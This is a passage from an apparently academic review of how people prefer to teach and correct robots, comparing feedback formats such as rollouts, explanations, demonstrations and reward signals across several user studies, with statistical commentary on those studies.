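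The coffee study gives some support to P11, because participants translated the robot's phrase about the laptop in opposite ways. Translating from space into words can be hard too. In *Implementation and Evaluation of multimodal input/output channels for task-based industrial robot programming* (2015), 25 of 30 participants preferred touch to speech for instructing an industrial robot. Most were unsure how to describe a specific point on an object, and one refused to try because he thought it made no sense. Speech did better when participants only had to name an object to select it, which requires much less translation than describing a point on its surface. Participants who had used a handheld programming device expected to like speech least for selecting objects, with an average rank of 3.4 out of 4, but after trying it they ranked it second, at 2.4.

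Human learners seem to ask questions that are easier for their teachers to answer. In the first experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz, 62% of the questions involved handling the objects or gesturing. One participant held a block level and asked whether the motion was possible without tilting it. About 81% of the questions needed only a yes or no, and only 10% of the feature questions were open requests for a value, such as how far to lower something. The robot's statement that it was uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop is much closer to those open requests. A human learner would more likely have held the mug near the laptop and asked, "Is this too close?" P11 might have found that easier to respond to than either an explanation or a rollout. Merker and colleagues propose a related change, in which the robot first asks whether the feature matters at all, but they haven't tested it.

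Having more to think about doesn't always make teaching less pleasant. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025) describes a system that shows people, as they demonstrate a movement, whether the robot could physically perform it. The researchers conclude that the feedback gave people slightly more to consider but increased their sense of accomplishment, because they felt they were contributing useful data. The form of feedback also matters. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), visual feedback improved people's ratings of their own performance when they inserted a peg, while touch feedback increased effort and frustration when they traced a circle. Both systems showed people what the robot could physically do rather than what it had misunderstood, so the comparison with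 P11 is loose.

*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak and colleagues, 2010) also found that people preferred a robot that asked questions to one that learned passively, and thought it was more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach. Still, Cakmak and Thomaz report from their earlier work that people dislike a constant stream of questions and sometimes ignore the ones they consider bad. P11 did not choose a silent robot, since the robot in Unguided still asked for a demonstration. Before the other two conditions, the experimenter reminded participants to focus on what the robot didn't understand. The introduction to Unguided left out this reminder, so P11 may have enjoyed a less demanding task.

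### Why these reasons are weak evidence of causes

People can report a preference accurately and still be wrong about what caused it. P8 said Explanation made the task easier, but the group's average workload did not fall significantly. P8 may still be right, because P8's own workload may have fallen while somebody else's rose. Participants filled in the workload questionnaire after each condition, so the researchers could check whether those who voted for Explanation found it less demanding, but the paper reports only the averages for each condition.

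In the grid study, by contrast, people benefited without reporting it. Participants who saw the robot's paths predicted its behaviour better than the other group, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their own understanding, their teaching or the mental demand of the task. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because each person experienced only one version and had nothing to compare it with. Participants in the coffee study could compare all three requests, but nobody told them how well the robot had learned from each.

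Participants' reasons also resemble what the experimenter and the robot had told them. Before Explanation, the experimenter said that the robot would specify the part of the task it didn't understand and that participants should focus on that part. P4 and P8 then praised direction and focus. In Rollout, the robot introduced its path with "This is how I think I should do it", and P7 praised seeing the path the robot thought was best. Participants may have been describing their experience honestly, or they may have repeated the wording they had just heard. Even someone who voted almost at random could have given the same reasons when asked.

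The wording of the preference question also matters. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) compared guiding a robot arm by hand with two ways of controlling it remotely, a virtual-reality controller and a desktop device called a SpaceMouse. People preferred hand guidance for controlling the robot but the remote methods for large-scale data collection. The coffee study asked for one overall preference, so P4 may have judged which request taught the robot best, and P11 which was easiest.

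A better test would change the supposed cause and see whether the preference changes with it. If P8 is right about attention, an explanation that names three features should appeal less than one that names a single feature. If P6 is right about repair, people like P6 should prefer pushing the arm off its path over watching a rollout and then demonstrating from scratch. If translation put P11 off, P11 should like explanations more when a spoken answer is enough. None of the experiments described here included these comparisons.

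### What each group would lose

If the robot offered only rollouts, P4 and P8 would see how it moves but not which part of the movement it was unsure about. They would have to diagnose the problem themselves, which participants in the coffee study often failed to do.

With only an explanation, P6 and P7 would know that the laptop was the problem, but not whether the arm was passing too close to it or taking an unnecessarily wide route. They would have no path to correct and could not judge how large a change to make. Showing the path as well as naming the feature would give both groups what they asked for, but it would take longer, and the study did not include that combination.

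If the robot gave no guidance, P4 and P8 would lose their direction, and P6 and P7 would lose their starting point. The algorithm's assumption that a person had concentrated on one feature would also no longer be justified.

P11 would lose least from a rollout, which takes a little time to watch but still lets P11 demonstrate naturally. Ignoring an explanation is riskier. If P11 heard that the robot was uncertain about the laptop but carried the mug in the usual way, ASQ would treat the distance to the laptop as deliberate and largely disregard how level P11 had kept the mug.

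## Do preferences come from the person or from the task?

P6 preferred repairing a path to planning one, and P11 preferred to be left alone, but both voted after moving the same mug across the same table. Their preferences may have depended more on the task than on their temperaments, and they might have voted differently a week later. If people's preferences do stay the same across tasks and over time, a robot could learn each person's favourite request once and keep using it.

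### What a single vote can show

A simple equation keeps these possibilities apart. It describes how much person i likes format j in task k at the moment a researcher asks:

liking = a_j + b_ij + c_jk + e

Here a is how much people like the format in general, b is how much more or less this person likes it than others do, and c is how much the task raises or lowers everyone's liking for it. The last term, e, is whatever else swayed the answer that day, such as tiredness or a demonstration that went badly. Lasting differences between people require a large b. When each person votes only once, every vote contains the sum of b and e, and no analysis can separate them.

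Researchers sometimes attribute differences in preference to the person. In *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021), ten people tried two ways of correcting a robot that picks objects up without stopping. Some found it easier to fix the path first and raise the speed afterwards, because they were less likely to spoil one while changing the other. The paper reports "clear personal preferences", but preferences that were clear on the day may not last.

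Chance produces a split very easily. Suppose twelve people are indifferent between three requests and each picks one at random. The probability that a particular request gets no votes is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. The probability that all three get at least one vote is

1 − 3 × (2/3)^12 + 3 × (1/3)^12 ≈ 0.977

In about 98% of such groups, every request would have at least one supporter, so the 5/5/2 split in the coffee study cannot prove lasting differences between people.

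A second vote from the same twelve people would tell us much more. If they all had the same leanings, and the shares stayed at 5, 5 and 2 out of 12, each person would have a 37.5% chance of picking the same request twice, which is (5/12)² + (5/12)² + (2/12)². We would then expect four or five people to repeat their vote. Ten or more would do so by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so chance would be a poor explanation for that result. Twelve people could be enough to show that people differ, if the differences are strong, although they are too few to establish which request is most popular.

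Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug seems to suit one patient and not another. In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, each patient takes four common drugs for high blood pressure, one at a time, and then repeats two of them. Without the repeats, the researchers could not tell whether a patient did better because of the drug, the season, or day-to-day variation. *Response heterogeneity*, which discusses psychiatry and chronic pain, notes that trials of this kind are rare because they are long and expensive. Such trials also depend on each treatment wearing off completely before the next one starts.

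That assumption is harder to defend in robot teaching, because a person who has learned to guide an arm still knows how in the next condition. The PHYSIC patients also don't know which drug they are taking, whereas a teacher knows when the robot has just shown her a path. She might repeat her vote only because she remembers it, so the second vote should come weeks later.

Repeating the vote on the same task separates b from e. Separating the person from the task also requires votes on a different task. If P6 chose Rollout for both the mug and folding towels, that would suggest the preference comes from P6. If most people switched from Rollout to Explanation for the towels, that would suggest it comes from the task. A person could also have a different favourite for each task, in a combination nobody else shares, and detecting that would take repeated votes on both tasks.

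### Four formats in two tasks

Koppol and colleagues made the broadest comparison of response formats, with 144 online participants. They grouped the ways people teach machines into four types. In showing, the person produces an example. In categorizing, she labels one, for instance with a thumbs-up. In sorting, she ranks several, and in evaluating, she changes one or marks its good and bad parts.

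The types differ on four dimensions. The first is the number of actions in the query that the person has to process, and the second is the number she gives back. The third is the number of ways she can single out parts of the query to respond to, and the fourth is the number of possible responses. The table applies the formulas for these dimensions to an imaginary lunar-lander flight of ten steps, with four controls to choose from at each step.

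| Type | Actions in the query | Actions in the response | Ways to single out parts | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing (fly it yourself) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| Categorizing (thumbs-up or thumbs-down) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sorting (pick the better of two) | 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Evaluating (mark the good steps) | 10 | 0 to 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Koppol and colleagues expected formats with longer responses and more possible responses to be more demanding and less usable. By that reasoning, flying the lander should have been the hardest.

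Half of the participants worked with the lander and the other half captioned photographs. Everybody used all four formats, in an order balanced across participants, and answered five questions in each. The captioning group typed a one-word caption, gave a proposed caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two captions, and used a grid to mark the parts of the photograph that best justified a caption.

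Both groups found evaluating the most frustrating, the most needlessly complex and the hardest to use. It also took them the longest and felt the most mentally demanding. The two groups did very different work but agreed on this, so the problem probably lies in the format, at least in the versions the researchers built. Evaluating had fewer possible responses than showing. The lander version had fewer than the table suggests because participants used a slider to mark a single continuous stretch, which gives 55 options for ten steps.

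Showing the AI what to do was among the easiest formats, even though there were a million possible flights to choose from. Koppol and colleagues suspect that people take mental shortcuts. A pilot doesn't consider every flight she could make, and someone captioning a photograph doesn't consider every word she knows.

As with the captions, felt and measured effort didn't match for the lander. Participants didn't rate flying as significantly more demanding than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they reacted more slowly to the pink circle while flying. They had to press a key to respond to the circle while already pressing keys to steer, so the delay may reflect occupied hands more than mental effort.

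In the final rankings, the order of the top three formats reversed between the tasks:

| Group rank | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Showing | Categorizing |
| 2 | Sorting | Sorting |
| 3 | Categorizing | Showing |
| 4 | Evaluating | Evaluating |

The other measures don't fully explain these rankings. In the captioning task, people were more confident in captions they had typed themselves than in any other kind of answer, but the group still ranked showing third. Effort also doesn't explain why sorting ranked above categorizing for the lander. Perhaps people enjoy landing a spacecraft more than judging someone else's landing, and find thinking up captions a chore, but the researchers did not ask.

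Koppol and colleagues conclude that the task can affect which format people prefer. The reversal is suggestive, but it comes from comparing two separate groups of 72 people, so we can't tell whether the same person's preference would change between tasks. The researchers chose not to test statistically for differences between the tasks, partly because separate groups may use a rating scale differently. The formats also matched only loosely across tasks. "Showing" meant steering with four keys in one task and typing a word in the other, so someone could enjoy the first and dislike the second without having any opinion about showing in general.

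### What a group ranking hides

To produce a group ranking with the Condorcet method, the researcher counts, for each pair of options, how many people ranked one above the other. The option that beats every rival comes first. Suppose nine people rank three formats:

- Four rank showing first, sorting second and labelling third.
- Three rank labelling first, sorting second and showing third.
- Two rank sorting first, labelling second and showing third.

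Sorting beats showing by five votes to four, because the last two groups both prefer sorting. It also beats labelling by six to three, and labelling beats showing by five to four. The group ranking is therefore sorting, labelling, showing. Only two people put sorting first, and showing ranks last despite having the most first-place votes.

Sorting is a reasonable choice for a designer who can offer only one format, since nobody ranked it last. But we can learn almost nothing from the group ranking about whether people differ, because nine people who all ranked sorting first, labelling second and showing third would produce the same group ranking as these nine, who split into three camps.

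One person's change of mind can also alter a group ranking. If one of the two people who put sorting first instead ranked showing first, sorting second and labelling third, showing would beat each rival by five to four and move from last place to first. Koppol and colleagues report the final orders but not the margins, so the reversal between the lander and the captions could reflect a large shift in opinion or different answers from a few people.

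### The same people in two tasks

Asking the same people about both tasks removes one of these doubts. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* with 25 people who steered a robot arm with a joystick. Under shared autonomy, the robot guessed which object the person was heading for and helped steer towards it. When the guess was wrong, the person had to steer against the help. The researchers varied how the robot revealed its guess, but everybody responded with the same joystick, so the study is closer to one about request formats.

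Participants tried four displays, two visual and two spoken. The sparse visual display drew a box around the robot's best guess, and the rich one drew boxes around all the candidates, each with a label and a confidence score. The sparse spoken display announced the robot's best guess whenever it changed, and the rich one read out the confidence in each likely candidate. Participants also tried the shared control without any display, and steering with no help.

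They did two tasks. In the shelving task, they put sports drinks on one shelf and mustard bottles on another. The sorting task was more cluttered, with six objects on the table, three of which had to go into the right recycling bins in a fixed order. After each task, participants chose their favourite version. Converted from percentages to people, the votes were:

| Version | Shelving | Sorting |
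|---|---|---|
| Visual, rich | 13 | 4 |
| Visual, sparse | 6 | 12 |
| Spoken, rich | 0 | 2 |
| Spoken, sparse | 3 | 4 |
| Shared control, no display | 2 | 1 |
| No help from the robot | 1 | 2 |

The favourite changed from the rich visual display, with 52% of the vote, to the sparse one, with 48%. At least ten of the 25 people must have changed their vote, because the rich display's total fell by nine and the total for no display fell by one. The totals would also fit if all 25 had changed.

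Belsare and colleagues found that votes within each task were not evenly spread. This shows that each task had favourites, but not that the favourites changed between tasks. The totals allow a rough test of whether the change was due to chance. If it was, people should have been as likely to switch to the rich visual display as to switch away from it. Instead, the display had a net loss of nine people, with between nine and thirteen switching away and between zero and four switching to it. Chance would produce a shift that lopsided between 0.4% and 4.9% of the time, depending on the exact numbers. The test is somewhat generous because it uses the display whose support changed most, but the shift is probably real.

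The most likely cause is clutter, since six boxes with six scores would be hard to read while steering. One participant liked the confidence scores while shelving, but while sorting "did not even look at the labels or the numbers". However, Belsare and colleagues describe randomising the order of the displays within each task, but do not mention randomising the order of the tasks. If everybody shelved first, they had far more practice with the robot by the time they sorted, and may no longer have needed to see its reasoning. Practice would then explain part of what looks like an effect of the task.

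The split between visual display and speech stayed fairly stable across the two tasks. Nineteen people chose a visual display for shelving and sixteen did for sorting, while three chose speech for shelving and six did for sorting. Some of those who liked brief announcements said that speech let them keep their eyes on the objects instead of a screen. Their preference could well be a lasting one, but only if the same people chose speech for both tasks, and the totals don't show whether they did.

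A person's preference sometimes changes even when the equipment and the movements stay the same. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, most of the twelve participants preferred hand guidance for a specific task, but most preferred remote control for large-scale data collection, so at least two of them must have given different answers to the two questions.

### A minority that disagrees with the majority

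Other researchers argue that people differ enough that systems should adapt to each person. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, had 17 people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city with hidden roadblocks. At each intersection, a digital assistant suggested a turn and justified it with a sentence, a decision tree that laid out the logic step by step, or a saliency map that highlighted the relevant parts of the scene.

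About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Participants knew they could recognize a bad suggestion because it would mention something irrelevant, such as the time of day. They used one kind of explanation throughout each drive and ranked all three kinds at the end.

As a group, participants liked language explanations best, saliency maps second and decision trees least, and all the differences were significant. But a fifth of them preferred trees to maps. Language also helped people reject bad advice more often than maps did, yet over a quarter of participants did best with something other than language. Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that giving everybody the majority's favourite would serve many people badly.

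Some people don't share the majority's preference, but they may not be a distinct type of person. In the noisily rational model, if β times the difference in liking were about 1.4, people with identical tastes would rank maps above trees 80% of the time and report the opposite order the other 20% by chance. Tambwekar and colleagues reduced this noise by adding up answers to five ranking questions, so a single slip would not have reversed anybody's order. But people answered all five in one sitting, so a bad last drive with one kind of explanation could have affected every answer.

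Asking each person more than once would help here too. Suppose that a fifth of people have a lasting preference for trees over maps and the rest prefer maps, but that everybody votes against their own lasting preference 20% of the time. When somebody votes for trees once, the probability that she has a lasting preference for them is only 50%. After two votes for trees it is 80%, and after three it is 94%. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* describes a related approach for patients. When there is little information about a patient, the best prediction is a weighted average of her own results and everybody else's, with more weight on her own as they accumulate.

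In the later paper *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, the same research group (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) first found the same overall order of preference among 30 people, though these may include the 17 from the preliminary report. In a second study with 60 people, the assistant asked participants after every intersection whether they would like more explanations of the kind they had just seen. It used their answers to choose later explanations, and its balanced version also took into account which kind led each person to make mistakes.

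If people's preferences differed greatly and stayed stable, this kind of tailoring should have beaten a single format for everybody. Silva and colleagues found that people preferred the balanced assistant to one that picked explanations at random (p = .04), but found no significant difference between the balanced assistant and one that gave everybody sentences. This is weak evidence against large differences, because only some of the 60 participants made the second comparison. Each compared the balanced assistant with only one alternative. The balanced assistant was also weighing mistakes against preferences.

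People's answers also depended on when they were asked. An assistant that followed people's preferences alone got more positive answers than the balanced one during the drive (p = .02), but it seemed to do worse when people looked back afterwards. Silva and colleagues suspect that people cared more about reaching the goal than about getting the explanations they had asked for. The answers from the drives could also show how consistent each person was from one intersection to the next, but the paper reports only group comparisons.

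### Habits, experience and disability

People show lasting differences in a neighbouring field, the use of systems that accept speech together with other input. Oviatt, Lunsford and Coulston (2005), in *Individual in multimodal integration patterns*, followed 25 adults for six weeks as they used a map system of this kind. Some people gave both kinds of input at once, and others gave one after the other. Across 1,100 commands, everybody had a dominant pattern and kept to it 95–96% of the time. Those who gave one input after the other made half as many errors. Xiao, Girand and Oviatt (2002), in *Multimodal integration patterns in children*, found the same two groups among 24 children aged seven to ten.

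Someone choosing at random would not be that consistent over 44 commands, and e, the influence of the day, would have varied over six weeks, so the pattern is consistent with a large b. But Oviatt and colleagues measured what people did, not what they liked, and somebody may speak and point at the same time out of habit, without preferring it. Nobody seems to have followed people for weeks to see whether they keep preferring the same way of correcting a robot.

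Repeating a judgement can also reveal influences other than the person and the task. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), each participant compared the same 25 pairs of trajectories in three interfaces, and their choices could change with the interface. Noise alone would cause some disagreement, but when answers changed between a first-person view and a view from above, people tended to favour the more straightforward driving when they watched from above. The participants were choosing between trajectories, not formats, but a preference for a format could also depend on the interface.

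Even a single vote can be informative if it is related to a lasting trait of the person. The clearest evidence comes from Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak (2023), in *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots*. They had 23 people drive a robot around a kitchen from a web browser. Ten of the participants had motor impairments, and most of those ten had spinal cord injuries. In the last task, participants used the robot's gripper to pick up a piece of trash and drop it in a bin. The study tested remote control rather than correction, but many people also give demonstrations by remote control.

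Participants chose their own settings. They could drive the robot by pressing buttons laid over the camera view or by pointing to a path that the system drew on it. They could also choose whether pressing a button moved the robot for two seconds, moved it for as long as they held the button, or started it moving until they clicked again.

The two groups split almost identically between the displays. Among people without impairments, 46% chose the buttons and 54% the drawn path, compared with 44% and 56% among people with impairments. In both groups, most people preferred to press and hold. Nobody with a motor impairment chose the two-second steps, because the repeated clicking was tiring, but some people without impairments did, because they worried about damaging the robot if it moved continuously.

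One participant controlled the cursor with a head array, which could not hold down a button, so he could not use press-and-hold. This is a lasting difference between him and other people, but it comes from his equipment, and a designer could learn about it by asking what he used, without having him try every format and vote.

Experience may matter too, although the evidence is thin. Among people without impairments, those who chose the buttons rated their skill with technology at 3.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who chose the drawn path. But people with impairments chose the drawn path about as often as those without, even though they rated their skill higher on average (6.0 against 5.3), which is not what we would expect if skill decided the choice. The study of ways to control a robot arm recruited six people with experience of training robots and six with little or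 none, but it reports their preferences together.

Preferences in the kitchen study also changed within a single task. Several participants wanted to switch settings in the middle of the last task, for example to use the two-second steps when picking up the trash or dropping it in the bin. For them, crossing the room called for different controls than closing a gripper around something small. Some who had chosen press-and-hold noticed that short presses gave them small steps anyway.

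## What do people use when several tools are offered at once?

A home robot could accept several response formats at once, and its owner could combine them. The ones she used would depend partly on which others were available. An early experiment showed what people do when the tool they want is missing.

### Only a reward signal

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people played a video game in which they trained a virtual robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Players could drag the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1, but they couldn't tell Sophie what to do. If they clicked on an object first, the reward was supposed to be about that object. The algorithm didn't use these clicks, but the researchers recorded them to find out what players meant.

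The instructions described these rewards as feedback, which normally concerns something the robot has already done. Yet 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of the robot. They were telling the robot what to pick up next, not praising it, since an empty bowl isn't progress towards a cake. Eight of the players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object the robot had last used.

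The algorithm had no way to interpret such a hint. It used Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each situation and adjusts the estimate for the latest action after every reward:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best estimate for the next step − old estimate)

Suppose all the estimates are zero and the robot has just put down the spoon. A player clicks on the bowl and sends a reward of 1, meaning "now take this". The estimate for putting down the spoon rises to 0.3, while the estimate for picking up the bowl stays at zero. The robot is more likely to put down the spoon next time, although the player wanted it to pick up the bowl.

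Players also seem to have used rewards as encouragement. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most players already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Some said they thought it would learn better that way. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may also have felt the robot was ignoring them when they gave negative rewards, because it didn't visibly react.

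When people have no separate way to give hints and encouragement, they send them as rewards, and the algorithm treats them, like ordinary feedback, as judgments of the last action. Thomaz and colleagues proposed separate controls for hints and encouragement, with the right mouse button for pointing out the object to use next. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the simulated robot to accept guidance and found significant improvements on several measures of learning in a second user study.

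### Six more tools for teaching minigolf

Nearly two decades later, Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025), in *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, gave people many more channels. They recruited 33 people on a university campus to teach a robot arm to putt a golf ball into a hole. None had used this robot or its algorithm before.

Each participant watched 40 pairs of swings. After each pair, they could mark one, both, or neither as good by clicking a heart, so this was looser than a strict comparison. Fifteen people had only the hearts, and the other 18 also had six more tools.

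To see what the tools did, it helps to know how the robot learned. The algorithm represented each swing as a list of numbers and kept an average swing, plus a measure of how much new swings should vary around it. After every pair, it moved the average towards the swings people had liked. A liked swing scored 100 and a disliked one −100, and scores shrank by a tenth each round so that recent opinions counted more. Each swing's influence on the new average was

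influence ∝ exp(−10 × (1 − s))

where s is the score rescaled so that the worst swing gets 0 and the best gets 1. If a person liked one swing in the latest pair and disliked the other, the liked swing had about 22,000 times as much influence. A swing she had liked in the previous round still had about 61% as much influence as the new favourite.

The person gave guidance by clicking a signpost to mark a swing as a model for later ones, without explaining anything. The marked swing then scored 150 instead of 100, and older scores fell by half instead of a tenth. In the example above, the previous favourite would drop from 61% of the new one's influence to about 2%, so the robot would practically start again from the marked swing.

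The name "Correction" is also misleading, because the person didn't change the swing. She clicked an eraser to mark it as one to avoid, which lowered its score to −150 and gave it extra negative weight. By the published formulas, this should usually have made little difference, because a disliked swing already had about 1/22,000 of the influence of a liked one, and a Correction reduced that to about 1/440,000. The tool could matter more before the person had liked anything.

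Demonstration let the person guide the arm through a swing by hand. That swing became the new average, and the algorithm discarded all earlier feedback. Fallback let her save a good swing and load it later. Saving also marked the swing as Guidance, and loading it had the same effect as a demonstration.

The last two tools were sliders. The exploration slider controlled how much new swings varied, although the variation also shrank over time regardless of the setting. The speed slider made all the robot's swings faster or slower after the algorithm had generated them, so it changed the robot's behaviour without teaching it anything.

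### More hits, but from which tool?

The robot hit the hole an average of 25.56 times in 80 swings with all the tools, compared with 8.33 times with only the hearts (p = .0013). The first hit also came sooner, after about 18 swings instead of 35, though this difference was not significant (p = .08). Average satisfaction was 4.17 out of 5 with the extra tools and 3.31 without them (p = .02).

Beierling and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference in hits is good evidence that the full set of tools helped. It doesn't show that people benefited from being able to choose how to teach, because one or two of the tools might account for most of the improvement. Control over speed is an obvious candidate, since a ball that the robot hits too softly never reaches the hole, and people with only the hearts couldn't adjust speed directly.

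The measure of success may also have favoured the larger set of tools. The researchers counted hits throughout the session and asked participants to get as many as possible. Once the robot had found a good swing, people with the extra tools could turn Exploration down or save the swing and keep repeating it, while people with only the hearts had to wait for the variation to shrink by itself. Some of the extra hits may therefore have come from better control over when the robot stopped experimenting.

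Satisfaction is even harder to interpret, because each participant tried only one version, and those with more tools also saw the robot succeed three times as often. They may have been happier because they had a choice of tools or because they saw the ball go in more often.

### Use and liking came apart

The table shows how people with all the tools used them, how usable they found each one, and how its use correlated with hits.

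| Tool | People who used it | Share of all uses | SUS score | Correlation with hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 9 of 16 | 17.8% | 79.2 | −0.03 |
| Speed | 15 of 16 | 12.4% | 79.7 | +0.24 |
| Correction | 15 of 16 | 22.5% | 74.2 | −0.07 |
| Fallback, saving | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 72.7 for both | +0.01 |
| Fallback, loading | 8 of 16 | 3.5% | 72.7 for both | −0.01 |
| Exploration | 13 of 16 | 26.1% | 68.8 | −0.21 |
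| Demonstration | 4 of 16 | 0.7% | excluded | excluded |

The group had 18 members, but the paper gives usage as percentages that only make sense for 16 people. For example, 93.75% is exactly 15 out of 16, but 16.9 out of 18. The test statistics for hits also fit 16. The satisfaction figures for the other group fit 16 people as well, although that group had 15 members. Beierling and colleagues do not explain these differences, which are too small to overturn the main results.

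Most people used several tools. The average participant used about four of the five tools other than Demonstration, counting Fallback once for anyone who saved a swing. Asking people which single format they prefer may therefore miss how they would teach if they had the choice.

Participants also ranked the tools. Most ranked Guidance first or second. Speed got about as many first places, but its rankings varied more. Correction usually came in the middle, and opinions on Fallback were divided. Most participants ranked Exploration fourth or fifth. People who liked Guidance said it was an efficient way to reach the goal, while those who liked Correction said it quickly eliminated bad swings. Some valued Exploration for getting roughly the right swing quickly, but it also drew the most complaints that it was useless.

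These rankings don't match how much people used each tool. Exploration was the least popular but accounted for more than a quarter of all uses, while seven of the 16 people never used Guidance, the most popular. Frequent use can be a sign of trouble, since a person who can't tell what a slider does may keep moving it to find out. Guidance may also have ranked high partly because of who rated it. Its median SUS score was 79.17, which isn't possible with real answers because every SUS score is a multiple of 2.5. The median equals the average, which suggests that the researchers filled in missing answers with the average. If people who never used Guidance didn't rate it, its score came mostly from people who had chosen to use it.

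### Why almost nobody gave a demonstration

Four people opened the Demonstration screen, but only two completed a demonstration. The button was prominent, and both the experimenter and the screen explained it. The researchers also knew that demonstrations could be useful, because they could teach the task in fewer than 20 swings with a strategy that included demonstrations, Guidance and saved swings.

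Beierling and colleagues suggest that people found guiding the arm too much effort, felt intimidated by the robot, or didn't see what a demonstration would add. Effort alone doesn't seem to be enough of an explanation. Participants in the coffee study guided an arm by hand many times and reported fairly low workload. But they had no other way to respond, whereas the minigolf participants could click a heart. Carrying a mug slowly is probably also easier than making a heavy arm hit a ball at the right speed. People ranked demonstration first in the lunar-lander task, where it only meant pressing keys.

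A demonstration also replaced everything the robot had learned. The experimenter described what each tool did but not how the algorithm worked, so it is unclear how many participants realised this. Those who did may have been reluctant to give up their progress. People showed a similar reluctance with Fallback, saving swings almost five times as often as they loaded them. The researchers suspect that saving felt safe, while loading an old swing meant risking the current one.

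The two completed demonstrations suggest that people will seldom volunteer to teach in a laborious way when an easier way seems to be working, though they are weak evidence of whether people dislike teaching by example. If a system needs a demonstration, it may have to ask for one and explain why.

### Why the correlations are weak evidence

Guidance was popular but had no measurable link to hits. Lower Exploration was associated with more hits, though people disliked the tool. These correlations are not enough to show that people liked the wrong tools.

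The six correlations that Beierling and colleagues report are small. Even the largest, for Speed, accounts for less than 6% of the variation in ranks. A standard (Bonferroni) correction for six tests would require a p-value below about .008, but the lowest was .01, for Correction, whose correlation of −0.07 is close to zero.

Working backwards from the p-values also gives very different numbers of observations: about 75 for Speed, about 115 for Exploration, and more than a thousand for Correction. With at most 18 participants, most of these must be repeated attempts by the same people. Attempts by one person tend to resemble each other, so a test that treats them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

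Less Exploration may have led to more hits, but hits may also have led participants to reduce Exploration. The researchers' own strategy was to reduce it after a success, and participants may have worked out the same strategy. Variation also shrank automatically as the session went on, while the robot was improving for other reasons. Correction could be associated with fewer hits even if it helps, because people mark bad swings when the robot is doing badly.

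Guidance could have helped without this showing in these figures, because marking a swing affects later swings and the researchers compared tool use and hits attempt by attempt. Participants also used Guidance in different ways, and they could mark swings that were poor examples. Researchers could measure what each tool contributes by withholding one tool, chosen at random, from each group.

### Tools with a visible effect

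Beierling and colleagues suggest that people liked Guidance because it gave them a sense of control and they associated it with swings that had gone well. How easy each tool's effect was to see could explain more of the ranking. After someone marked a swing as Guidance, the next swings would tend to resemble it, and after they moved the Speed slider, the next swings would be obviously faster or slower. Exploration changes how much swings vary, which is harder to judge from two swings, and participants complained that its effects were ambiguous.

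Players of the cake game also judged a control by what they could see it do. Many tried rewarding particular objects at first, then stopped because it "did not seem to be working". They were right, because the algorithm treated those rewards like any others. But players gave more rewards overall as training went on, and said they had realised their feedback was helping. Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues (2006) concluded in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, from later versions of the game and work with a physical robot, that making the learner more transparent can change how people teach it and improve what it learns.

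A robot's behavior can also mislead people about whether it is learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and compared how often each robot updated what it knew with how often it appeared to. Some robots learned nothing during the interaction, but their gaze or scripted reactions made them seem to be learning, and teachers adjusted their demonstrations in response. Dallas and colleagues argue that in these cases, offering people many ways to give feedback can hide the fact that the robot isn't learning. The arm that people corrected in the shape-placing experiment wasn't learning either.

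The review covers only 20 studies, all from the reference list of one earlier paper. Its claims about what teachers perceived are inferences from how each robot displayed its learning, not reports from the teachers. A control can also be popular or satisfying to use without being useful.

### Patterns in how people teach

People also mix formats when they can teach however they like. In *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student*, Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues (2011) had people teach what they believed was a computer but was secretly controlled by another person. In a pilot with six pairs, the teachers taught it to build a wall out of blocks in a virtual world. They named the blocks, gave step-by-step instructions, stated rules and praised good work, often switching between these within a single procedure.

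In a second pilot, how people taught depended on whether the robot could reply. Five people taught a small robot to find treasure among coloured blocks. Two had a robot that couldn't reply, and they walked it through the task as if they were programming it. The other three had a robot that could send a few stock phrases, such as "I didn't understand". They asked more questions and ran small tests of what it had learned. Both groups gave more complex instructions when the robot succeeded and simpler ones when it failed. The groups were tiny, but the results suggest that a person's way of teaching is partly a reaction to the learner. According to *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions* (2021), Kaochar and colleagues recommend interfaces that let people teach in one way, refine the result in others, and test the learner as they go.

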